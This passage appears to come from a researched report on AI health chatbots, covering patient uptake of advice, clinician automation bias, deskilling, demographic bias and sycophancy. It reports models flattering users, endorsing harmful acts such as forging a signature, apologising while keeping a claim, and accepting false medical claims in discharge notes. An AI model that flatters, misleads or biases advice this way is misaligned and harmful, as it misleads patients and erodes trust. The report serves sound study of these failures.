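Questionnaire users showed the same pattern but were less willing to follow the advice at all three levels. This difference means little, because visitors chose which version to use, and 31.2% of chatbot users answered the question compared with 5.9% of questionnaire users. The authors also work for Infermedica, the company that runs the site.

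The difference between reassuring and alarming advice is too large to dismiss easily, but it has several possible explanations. Some visitors may have made up symptoms out of curiosity. Others may have planned to drive to the hospital when the chatbot recommended an ambulance, which is a sensible partial response. Some will have thought, perhaps rightly, that the advice was too cautious.

If people treat general chatbots in the same way, most will follow wrong advice to stay at home, but many will ignore advice to go to the emergency department, whether or not it is correct. Over-cautious advice may therefore waste less time than tests of models alone suggest. The man with the heart attack, who sought emergency care when an AI system prompted him to, may have been less typical than the man with double vision.

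People do not always do what they intend to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, notes that the evidence on whether people follow chatbot advice comes largely from their stated intentions rather than their observed behavior.

### Doctors and students with the same tools

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known trial with clinicians, found that physicians given an LLM alongside their usual resources did not reason significantly better about cases than physicians with only the usual resources. This was disappointing because clinicians ought to do better than patients, since they know which facts matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. The LLM by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so it could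 have helped the physicians who had it more than it did.

A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had a very different result. Fifty-eight physicians worked through up to six written cases after training in how to use LLMs. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without, and took about as long per case. Doctors may well need AI training, as the paper argues from this result, but both groups had received it, so the trial can't show that training made the difference. The doctors without an LLM also scored low, which left more room for improvement.

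AI advice can also make medical students' diagnoses much more accurate. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 students in Germany tried to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use books and websites, and the other half could also use ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The students with ChatGPT chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. They were also more accurate than ChatGPT's own first suggestions, which were right 71.6% of the time. On the first case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with ChatGPT were right, and none of the others were.

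GPT-4o was also one of the models in Bean and colleagues' study, so the difference can't be due to a better model. The students had enough medical knowledge to judge its suggestions. Unlike patients at home, they also had a complete, well-written case to paste in. They had to enter all of it with a prepared prompt, and redo it if they left anything out, which removed the first of the losses that Bean and colleagues had found.

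The size of the students' gain is uncertain. The study used only three cases, all from a public teaching website, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them. The students with ChatGPT also answered every case once before using it. On the second case, 73.5% of these first answers were correct, compared with 55.9% of the control group's answers, so the ChatGPT group may have been better or more diligent from the start.

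### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as one otherwise would. For example, a doctor might notice a strange blood test result that they would normally investigate, but let it go because software has already offered a diagnosis. Researchers study this bias in people using LLMs by giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong.

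*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues from the summer of 2025. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

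The physicians with error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered accuracy from about 90% to about 62% on the cases they affected, so the physicians still got most of those cases right. The drop is large for doctors who had just been trained to look out for such errors and were free not to use ChatGPT.

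But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the effect of being misled by wrong advice from that of missing out on correct advice. Suppose a doctor would have missed a diagnosis alone, but correct advice would have supplied it. If the advice is wrong, she misses the diagnosis, as she would have without AI. Automation bias in the strict sense requires that she would otherwise have got it right, or at least have checked. Qazi and colleagues show that wrong advice is much worse than correct advice, but not that advice with errors in half of the cases is worse than no advice.

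Roemer and colleagues' trial can separate these effects because the students answered before and after they used ChatGPT. Their second case was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT gave the correct diagnosis to only six of the 34 students and suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis to 23. That disease begins before the age of 16 by definition, and the woman had been ill for only four months. Even so, after the students used ChatGPT, the number who chose it rose from one to 13. The number with the correct diagnosis fell from 25 to 18, so at least seven students gave up a correct answer.

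Students could easily expose the error by asking ChatGPT a follow-up question. Two who had started with the correct diagnosis asked about the age limit for juvenile idiopathic arthritis, and both kept that diagnosis. Only half of the students asked any follow-up question during the trial.

Before the students used ChatGPT, those who felt more confident were more likely to be right. Afterwards, they felt more confident on average, but their confidence was no longer clearly related to whether they were right. Someone who checks answers only when they feel unsure would therefore have checked the wrong ones about as often as the right ones.

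Doctors can also rely too little on an LLM. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial seem to have done so, since they gained little from a model that performed better than they did. How the advice is presented also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians' scores rose by 7.6 percentage points when they saw cues about the likely accuracy of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors.

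### When a human check adds accuracy

Hospitals often try to make AI safe by having a clinician review its output. The US health agency AHRQ points out that this assumes people are effective and consistent reviewers, which they aren't always. A reviewer improves accuracy only if her changes correct more answers than they make wrong.

The students in Roemer and colleagues' trial got more diagnoses right than they would have by copying ChatGPT's first suggestions. The 34 students diagnosed three cases each, giving 102 answers. ChatGPT's first suggestion was right 73 times and wrong 29 times, while the students finished with 79 correct diagnoses. They rejected a correct suggestion and ended up with a wrong diagnosis 8 times, so they must have been right in 14 of the 29 cases where ChatGPT was wrong.

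The same students could lower accuracy if they checked a better system. Suppose they still corrected 48% of its errors (14 out of 29) and still spoiled 11% of its correct answers (8 out of 73), but the system was right 95% of the time. In 100 cases, they would correct two or three of the five errors and spoil about ten of the 95 correct answers, so accuracy would fall to about 87%. People might learn to overrule a better system less often, but they would have to become much more selective to keep accuracy at 95%.

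In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in a *JAMA* essay that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI, at least for some tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their main evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better.

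A doctor with AI can be less accurate than the AI alone and still much more accurate than the same doctor without it. In the Pakistani trial of physicians trained to use LLMs, access to an LLM raised scores by an adjusted 27.5 percentage points, but the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher still. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 52 clinical studies, similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, especially that of junior clinicians, but that the combination rarely does better than both the clinician and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first made their own judgement, which gives some reason to doubt that doing so protects people from automation bias.

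There is still little evidence specific to LLMs. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed ones that met their criteria. They could combine diagnostic and management scores from two of these, in which clinicians with an LLM scored about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians without one. But they estimate that a new study might find anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so the average is of little use to any particular hospital.

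Emanuel and his co-authors have not shown that doctors should stop checking AI. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they exempt radiology from their argument, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. One runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

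Counting correct answers also treats all errors alike. A doctor who orders ten unnecessary tests but catches one missed heart attack makes the system less accurate but possibly much safer. A check is most likely to help when the reviewer has information the AI lacks, such as how the patient looks, or tends to make different mistakes. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and an LLM were more accurate than those of either alone. Even medical students' diagnoses improved the results when researchers combined them with those of one or more LLMs.

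### Whether doctors lose their skills

Lange worries that specialists who keep deferring to a machine might lose the ability to check it. Researchers call this kind of loss deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

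Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI software performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If the fall was real and the software caused it, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients examined without AI.

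The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, so anything else that changed over those months, such as the mix of patients or the season, could have caused the fall. Age has a particularly large effect. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. After Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age and sex, the odds were still 31% lower after the software arrived, but they could not allow for differences that nobody had recorded. Given the role of chance, the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

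Even if the software did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight things, and looked less carefully when it was off. If so, their attention might return within days of the software being withdrawn, without the retraining that a lost skill would need. The study didn't follow the doctors through a longer period without AI, so it can't show whether they lost attention or skill.

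Other evidence on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about this kind of software. Doctors could plausibly learn from a system that keeps showing them growths they would have missed. The effect may depend on whether they learn from the highlights or rely on them instead of looking for growths themselves.

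*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which concerns software that spots things in images. An LLM that suggests diagnoses takes over a different kind of work, so the colonoscopy results may not apply to it. Students may also never acquire a skill that they leave to a machine from the start. Roemer and colleagues' students did far better with ChatGPT than without it, but they were not given a fourth case to solve alone, which might have shown whether they had learned any rheumatology.

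## How advice changes with who asks and what they want to hear

In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the same bleed around the brain in very similar words, but only one was advised to seek emergency care. The difference was probably due to chance. It would be worse if some groups regularly got poorer advice than others, or if chatbots tended to give people the answer they were hoping for.

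### The counterfactual test

In a counterfactual test, researchers change only a detail that should not matter. Suppose they give a chatbot two versions of 1,000 cases, identical except that the patient is a man in one and a woman in the other. The chatbot recommends urgent care for 620 of the men and 550 of the women, a gap of 7 percentage points. Comparing the two answers to each case shows that they differ in more than 70 cases, because the chatbot sometimes recommends urgent care only for the woman, which partly offsets the cases where it does so only for the man.

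| | Woman: urgent care | Woman: no urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| **Man: urgent care** | 510 | 110 |
| **Man: no urgent care** | 40 | 340 |

The advice changed in 150 cases. The chatbot recommended urgent care only for the man in 110 of them and only for the woman in 40, and this difference accounts for the 7-point gap. If 75 cases had changed in each direction, there would have been no gap, and anyone comparing only the totals would have missed all 150 changes.

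Some of these changes may have nothing to do with sex, because chatbots can answer identical questions differently. Researchers can measure this by asking the same version of each question twice. If the advice then changes in 80 cases, 40 in each direction, chance can explain all 40 changes in the woman's favour but only 40 of the 110 in the man's, which leaves 70 that need another explanation.

Counterfactual fairness, a formal definition used in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), allows for this randomness. A model is fair to a person in this sense if each possible output would be just as likely if only a characteristic such as the person's gender were different. A single changed answer therefore doesn't prove that a model is unfair.

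The test also doesn't show which answer was wrong. If the 110 patients were having heart attacks, the chatbot put the women in danger, but if they had colds, it wasted the men's time. Researchers need a reference answer for each case to tell which error the chatbot made.

A difference in advice isn't bias if it reflects a patient characteristic that is medically relevant. Pregnancy can make a drug dangerous, and some diseases are much more common in one sex or ethnic group, which affects how likely a symptom is to be serious. Researchers therefore try to leave out cases where the characteristic matters. Rickman, for example, removed records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. A patient's circumstances can matter too, since a homeless patient can't follow advice to rest at home.

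An average difference between groups justifies different advice only if it is relevant to the case. Even if depression is more common among gay men than straight men, a broken wrist is no more reason to send a gay man for a psychiatric assessment than to send a straight man for one.

### From skewed text to different advice

LLMs learn from what people have written, which includes stereotypes. Medical records can also mislead, because they show what care people received, not what they needed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, describes an older kind of program that used the cost of care to estimate need. If a group has received too little care, its costs will be low, and such a program will rate its members as healthier than they are. An LLM could pick up a similar pattern from text about the same patients, even if no developer chose to measure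 need by cost.

A user's race or sex can affect a model's advice even if the user doesn't state it. Names, dialect and spelling give clues to a person's background, and the model uses the whole message to calculate the probability of each fragment of its answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues cite research in which LLMs associated African American English with racial stereotypes. In their own experiments, they removed signs of gender from patients' messages and asked the models to guess each patient's gender. When they then changed the wording of the messages, the advice often changed by different amounts for the patients the models took to be men and those they took to be women. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups had different medical problems.

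### Labels such as income and sexuality

Mahmud Omar and co-authors published the largest test of how patients' social labels affect AI advice in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes changed their advice when only the background changed. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones.

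Other labels led the models to recommend more care. They were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. More care isn't always better. Invasive procedures carry risks, and a patient with stomach pain who is offered a psychiatric assessment may conclude, perhaps correctly, that nobody is taking the pain seriously.

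A ratio of six or seven doesn't show how many patients are affected, because a rise from 1% to 7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. The labels may also have had more influence than they would in an ordinary conversation. Few people mention their income or sexuality when they ask about chest pain, so a model may give such a detail extra weight. Hospital records often contain this information, however, so the results may apply better to software that reads records than to a chatbot used at home.

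*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* later found differences in the same direction for digestive complaints. Across 136,000 responses from ten LLMs, the odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for the control group. If the models recommended one for 20% of control patients, they would recommend one for about 27% of low-income patients.

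Bias can also vary with the task. Of the three Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often but judged that women needed less pain medication.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias reported it. This doesn't show that nearly all models are biased in every task, because the studies covered very different tasks, including recommendation letters, and researchers who find no bias may be less likely to publish. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, did report no significant effect of race or sex in ChatGPT Health.

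### Men and women in care records

Bias in LLMs can affect people who never use a chatbot, because social workers and clinicians use LLMs to summarise people's records. Rickman tested this with care records from a London local authority. He used an LLM to swap the gender in a copy of the notes on 617 older people, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", for example, but nothing else of substance. Four models then summarised both versions.

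Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health for men and 8% more related to mental health. It called people "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them in summaries about men. It also described 167 men's situations or histories as "complex", compared with 105 for women with identical notes. (These are counts of words across several summaries of each record, so one person can account for more than one.)

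In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma mostly left out women's conditions rather than inventing extra ones for men. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms across all four models and found only 18 cases in which a summary mentioned a diagnosis that was not in the notes.

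Gemma's language about men was more negative overall, but blunt descriptions of their problems may help men to get care, because councils allocate it according to need. Rickman did not test whether social workers who read the summaries would have made different decisions. Both newer models were also small versions from 2024, but they behaved very differently from each other, so a hospital or council can't assume that one model is fair because another is.

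### Typing errors and tone

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested whether the way a patient writes affects the advice. They took health questions from Reddit and from a set of cases about invented cancer patients, and made nine altered versions of each. Some had typing errors, extra spaces or no capital letters. In others, an LLM had swapped the patient's gender or rewritten the message in an anxious, uncertain tone or in more dramatic and emotional ("colorful") language. Four LLMs answered the questions, and one of them also recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or something similar.

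The researchers asked the original questions more than once and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice | Extra switches towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
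| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Typing errors made the advice less stable, but they did not clearly make the models more likely to tell people to stay at home, since the 1.0 in the last column could easily be due to chance. Colourful language had the largest effect in both columns, which could harm frightened patients. However, a small LLM rewrote the text and may sometimes have changed the medical content as well as the tone.

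Some changes also affected women more than men. After the researchers added extra spaces, for instance, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. After most of the changes, women were more likely than men to be wrongly told not to see a clinician.

In a separate test of diagnosis, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on average, whether the researchers swapped the patient's gender, added typing errors or put everything in capitals. The similarity of these drops suggests that the models were fragile in general rather than reacting to a particular kind of patient. Gourabathina and colleagues say they wanted to show that such edits change the models' answers, not that any particular edit reliably makes them better or worse.

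### Whether doctors are steadier

People who get biased advice from a chatbot might have got biased advice from a doctor too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) cites research linking patients' gender to differences in the treatment they receive, and Gourabathina and colleagues cite evidence that an uncertain or emotional tone affects how clinicians see patients. *The MedPerturb Dataset* compared clinicians and models on the same altered cases and found that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or style of writing changed.

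In a larger comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), ten doctors and five LLMs judged whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Each doctor saw at most one version of each case, so they couldn't notice what the researchers had changed. The reference answer for each case was the majority view of three doctors who had read the original version.

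On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the reference answers 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. Colourful language reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points and Qwen2.5's by about 16. For these two models and Llama 3.3, tone mattered more than gender. The models also tended to recommend more unnecessary care than doctors did, and often recommended even more after the wording changed. In the 2025 study, changes in wording had mostly reduced the care recommended, so patients can't predict whether an unusual message will lead to advice for more care or less.

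A doctor might have good reason to change the advice when a patient's tone changes, since someone who sounds desperate may be sicker. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two other models lost 13 or more.

The doctors' accuracy hardly changed on these cases, but this is weak evidence of how consistent doctors are, because the researchers had selected cases on which most doctors agreed with one another across versions. The result still shows that the models often changed their advice when doctors saw no reason to.

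These findings don't prove that doctors are less biased in practice, because the ten doctors were reading text on an annotation platform, without the tiredness and time pressure of a clinic, and could not see or hear the patients. The models were also old by September 2026, and the changes covered gender and tone but not race or income.

A model's bias can do more harm than one doctor's because millions of people may use the same model. But it is also easier to find, because researchers can give a model the same case 32 times with different patient backgrounds, whereas a doctor would soon notice the repetition. Developers can also correct a model for all its users at once.

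### Why training can reward agreement

Advice can also depend on what the user wants to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can cause sycophancy, even if developers don't intend it.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their blood pressure tablets because they feel fine. One answer congratulates them, and another warns them that high blood pressure often has no symptoms. A rater who knows little medicine may prefer the first because it is more pleasant. If raters choose the agreeable answer even 55% of the time when they can't tell which is right, a model that only maximises its ratings will agree with users every time in such cases, rather than 55% of the time, because the agreeable answer always has the better chance of being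 preferred. Other parts of training work against this, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

Research by Mrinank Sharma and co-authors, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. Sharma's team found that sycophancy is a general feature of models trained on human feedback, and traced it partly to biases in people's preferences. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University similarly calls it "a predictable by-product" of this kind of training in a letter to *Science*, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026).

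Users can discover some of the resulting errors themselves. If a chatbot wrongly agrees that a piece of code will work, the user finds out when the program fails. But if it wrongly agrees that someone was right to stop speaking to their sister, nothing so obvious reveals the mistake, and the user may rate the answer highly.

### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

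For one set of questions, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure for comparison is 0% only because the researchers selected the posts that way. Individual forum users often disagree, and a poster's friend might well have taken their side.

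The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, in 47% of the answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model gave such a clear verdict on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful actions, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten overall.

The choice of human baseline has been controversial. Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, prompted a reply from Cheng and colleagues, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. They accepted that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. But they defended comparing chatbots with uninvolved strangers, arguing that many users see AI as neutral and objective. The comparison seems fair for someone who asks who was right in an argument, but less so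 for someone who wants comfort after one.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans to test how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged that they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

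| Effect of agreement, compared with disagreement | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

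People nevertheless preferred the agreeable chatbot. They rated its answers 9–15% better, trusted it slightly more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". If developers use such ratings to train the next model, it may become even more sycophantic.

In one experiment, agreement affected participants' judgement about equally whether they knew the reply came from AI or believed another person had written it. The half who believed a person had written it did trust it more. A warmer, more human tone did not change this effect either, so making chatbots sound more neutral would probably not solve the problem.

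The experiments can't show whether agreement made people worse or criticism made them better, because they had no neutral group. The researchers had considered one but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the real conflicts, nobody checked who had been right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that always criticised would give them bad advice. The experiments also measured only what people intended immediately afterwards, so it is unknown whether fewer of those who received agreement made up with the other person.

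Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Researchers can't tell from a single conversation whether that happens. As with doctors' skills, they would have to follow people for much longer.

### When users disagree

Alnasser and colleagues tested how 14 models respond when a user objects to their answers, using 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history. After each answer, a simulated user objected, for example by calling it completely false or saying that the model was not qualified to give advice. The objections contained no new evidence, so they gave little reason to change the answers.

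The models kept their original claim in 65% of the 32,340 responses, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in fewer than 2%. On factual questions, about 96% of the original answers were correct, so a model that backed down was usually giving up a correct answer. The advice had no such check, and backing down may sometimes have been sensible.

The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise validated the objection in 85% of responses, but 59% of the responses with an explicit apology kept the original claim. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" might therefore think the model has corrected a mistake when it has repeated its original claim.

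On health advice, the models' most common reaction was to refer the user to someone else, often a doctor. They did this in 57% of responses, compared with 6% of responses about facts in all subjects. This is reasonable if the user can see a doctor, but it doesn't settle whether the original advice was right.

These conversations were artificial and ended after one objection. A worried person may argue for much longer, or may not need to argue because their first message shows what answer they want. The man with double vision hoped for a harmless explanation, and if his wording showed this, it could have influenced ChatGPT's reply.

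### False claims in medical language

Models can also go along with a false claim that the user believes or that appears in a document the user pastes in. In early 2026, a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers took some claims from social media, inserted others into real hospital discharge notes, and put the rest into 300 invented cases that doctors had checked.

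The models accepted the false information about a third of the time, according to Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*. They accepted about 9% of false claims in casual language from social media but 46% of those in discharge notes. One of these notes told a patient with bleeding in the oesophagus to drink cold milk daily. Mahmud Omar, who also co-wrote this study, told Live Science that models judge whether a claim "sounds like something a trustworthy source would say".

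This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Live Science describes the test as using the same claims in different language, whereas HealthExec reports that the claims came from different sources. Social media myths may be easier to recognise because people have often debunked them online. A cleaner test would put exactly the same claim in a forum post and a discharge note.

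Discharge notes are usually right, so it is also reasonable to trust them more than a stranger on the internet. The models' mistake was to trust a note even when it contradicted well-established medical knowledge. A doctor who read in a note that cold milk treats internal bleeding would suspect an error.

Models' responses to a false claim also depend on how someone argues for it. The researchers presented each claim once neutrally and ten times with a different logical fallacy each time, such as the argument that everyone knows a treatment works. Most of the fallacies made the models more sceptical. Users may therefore be at greater risk from a mistake stated calmly and professionally than from an obviously bad argument.

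Two earlier studies found related problems. In one, reported by Medical Economics (2025), six models repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, test results or symptoms in up to 83% of simulated cases. In the other, *When helpfulness backfires*, models complied with illogical requests for medical information even when they had the information needed to identify the flaw. The researchers attribute this to models putting helpfulness ahead of accuracy, which is close to sycophancy. Accepting a false discharge note is different, since the model may be deferring to the note rather than trying to please the user.

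### Whether newer models have improved

Developers have sometimes acted to reduce sycophancy. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Cheng and colleagues cite this episode but argue that companies have little incentive to go much further, because users prefer agreeable chatbots and return to them.

Models may have become less likely to give way when users object. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user asked "are you sure?". In their own test, models dropped or replaced their claims in about 17% of responses. The two experiments used different questions and objections, so comparing the figures doesn't show whether models have improved.

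Comparing models within the same test is more informative, and in this one newer or more capable models were not consistently more likely to keep their original claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of responses, while one small, old model did so in 40%. But Qwen2.5-7B, also small and old, did so in only 1.8%, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its claim far less often than average. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that such differences depend more on how developers train a model than on its size.

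The results for other kinds of bias are similarly mixed. Larger models tended to accept fewer false medical claims, with exceptions. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the *Nature Medicine* study, found that a model's size made no difference to demographic bias. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original cases, but MedGemma, one of the least accurate, was the most consistent when the wording changed.

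Developers have since replaced most of the commercial models in these studies with much more capable ones. Greater capability alone is not a good reason to expect the new models to be fairer or less sycophantic. A new model could diagnose illnesses more accurately than its predecessor and also give in to users more easily.

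## How well AI advice handles moral questions and personal values

Advice can be accurate, unbiased and free of flattery but still wrong for the person who gets it, because most practical advice rests on value judgements as well as facts. A doctor who recommends a treatment has to weigh its side effects against the illness, and a friend who tells you to forgive your brother has to judge what you owe him. Patients are largely entitled to decide how bad a side effect would be, but what you owe your brother isn't simply up to you, so an adviser who knows everything you want can still be wrong about it.

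### The value judgement in a choice of treatment

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments for a serious illness. Treatment A gives a 90% chance of survival but leaves 40% of survivors with a lasting side effect. Treatment B gives an 85% chance of survival and leaves only 5% of survivors with the side effect.

| | Healthy survival | Survival with the side effect | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
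| Treatment A | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Treatment B | 80.75% | 4.25% | 15% |

Suppose healthy survival scores 1, death scores 0, and survival with the side effect scores *u*, which is between 0 and 1. Multiplying each score by its probability gives treatment A an average of 0.54 + 0.36*u* and treatment B an average of 0.8075 + 0.0425*u*. A is better only if *u* is above about 0.84.

A patient with a *u* of 0.84 would be equally happy to have the side effect for certain or to take a gamble with an 84% chance of full health and a 16% chance of death. Someone who would refuse that gamble should choose A, and someone who would gladly take it should choose B. No medical study can show whether this patient would take it.

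Better facts can change which option is right for a patient. If new research showed that A causes the side effect in only 20% of survivors, A would be better for anyone with a *u* above about 0.64, so a patient with a *u* of 0.7 should switch from B to A. An AI system might well find that research before the patient's doctor does, but it would still need to know the patient's *u* to recommend the right option.

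A system that always recommends the treatment with the higher survival rate in effect sets *u* at 1, as if the side effect didn't matter, even though it may look neutral. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warned about such hidden values, using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that generated treatment recommendations. She argued that fixed, hidden values in these systems could move medicine back towards paternalism, in which patients have little say in what counts as best for them. She called for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's values and goals and helps doctors and patients decide together.

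Even if a system like this only advises, and the doctor and patient remain free to choose, they can't easily disagree with a value they don't know is built into the advice. A patient who sees only "A: recommended" may assume that the reasons are purely medical. If the system instead displayed that A is better for people who would accept the side effect to avoid a 16% risk of death, she could see that the choice also depends on her own judgement.

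Chatbots could be much more flexible than a system with fixed rankings, because they can ask patients what matters to them. But the patient may not know, especially if she has never met anyone with the side effect. A chatbot could describe what living with it is like, but if the description dwelt on the worst cases, it would lower her *u*, the value the chatbot was supposed to find out, and so push her towards B.

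### What a moral question requires

A woman might ask a chatbot whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. A good adviser would have to notice which details matter, such as a promise she once made that he could stay in his own house, and ask about things she hasn't mentioned, such as whether he is safe at night and whether her brother could help. The adviser would also have to weigh what she owes her father against what she owes her children. A friend might have to answer for advice that went badly, which most philosophers think a chatbot can't do.

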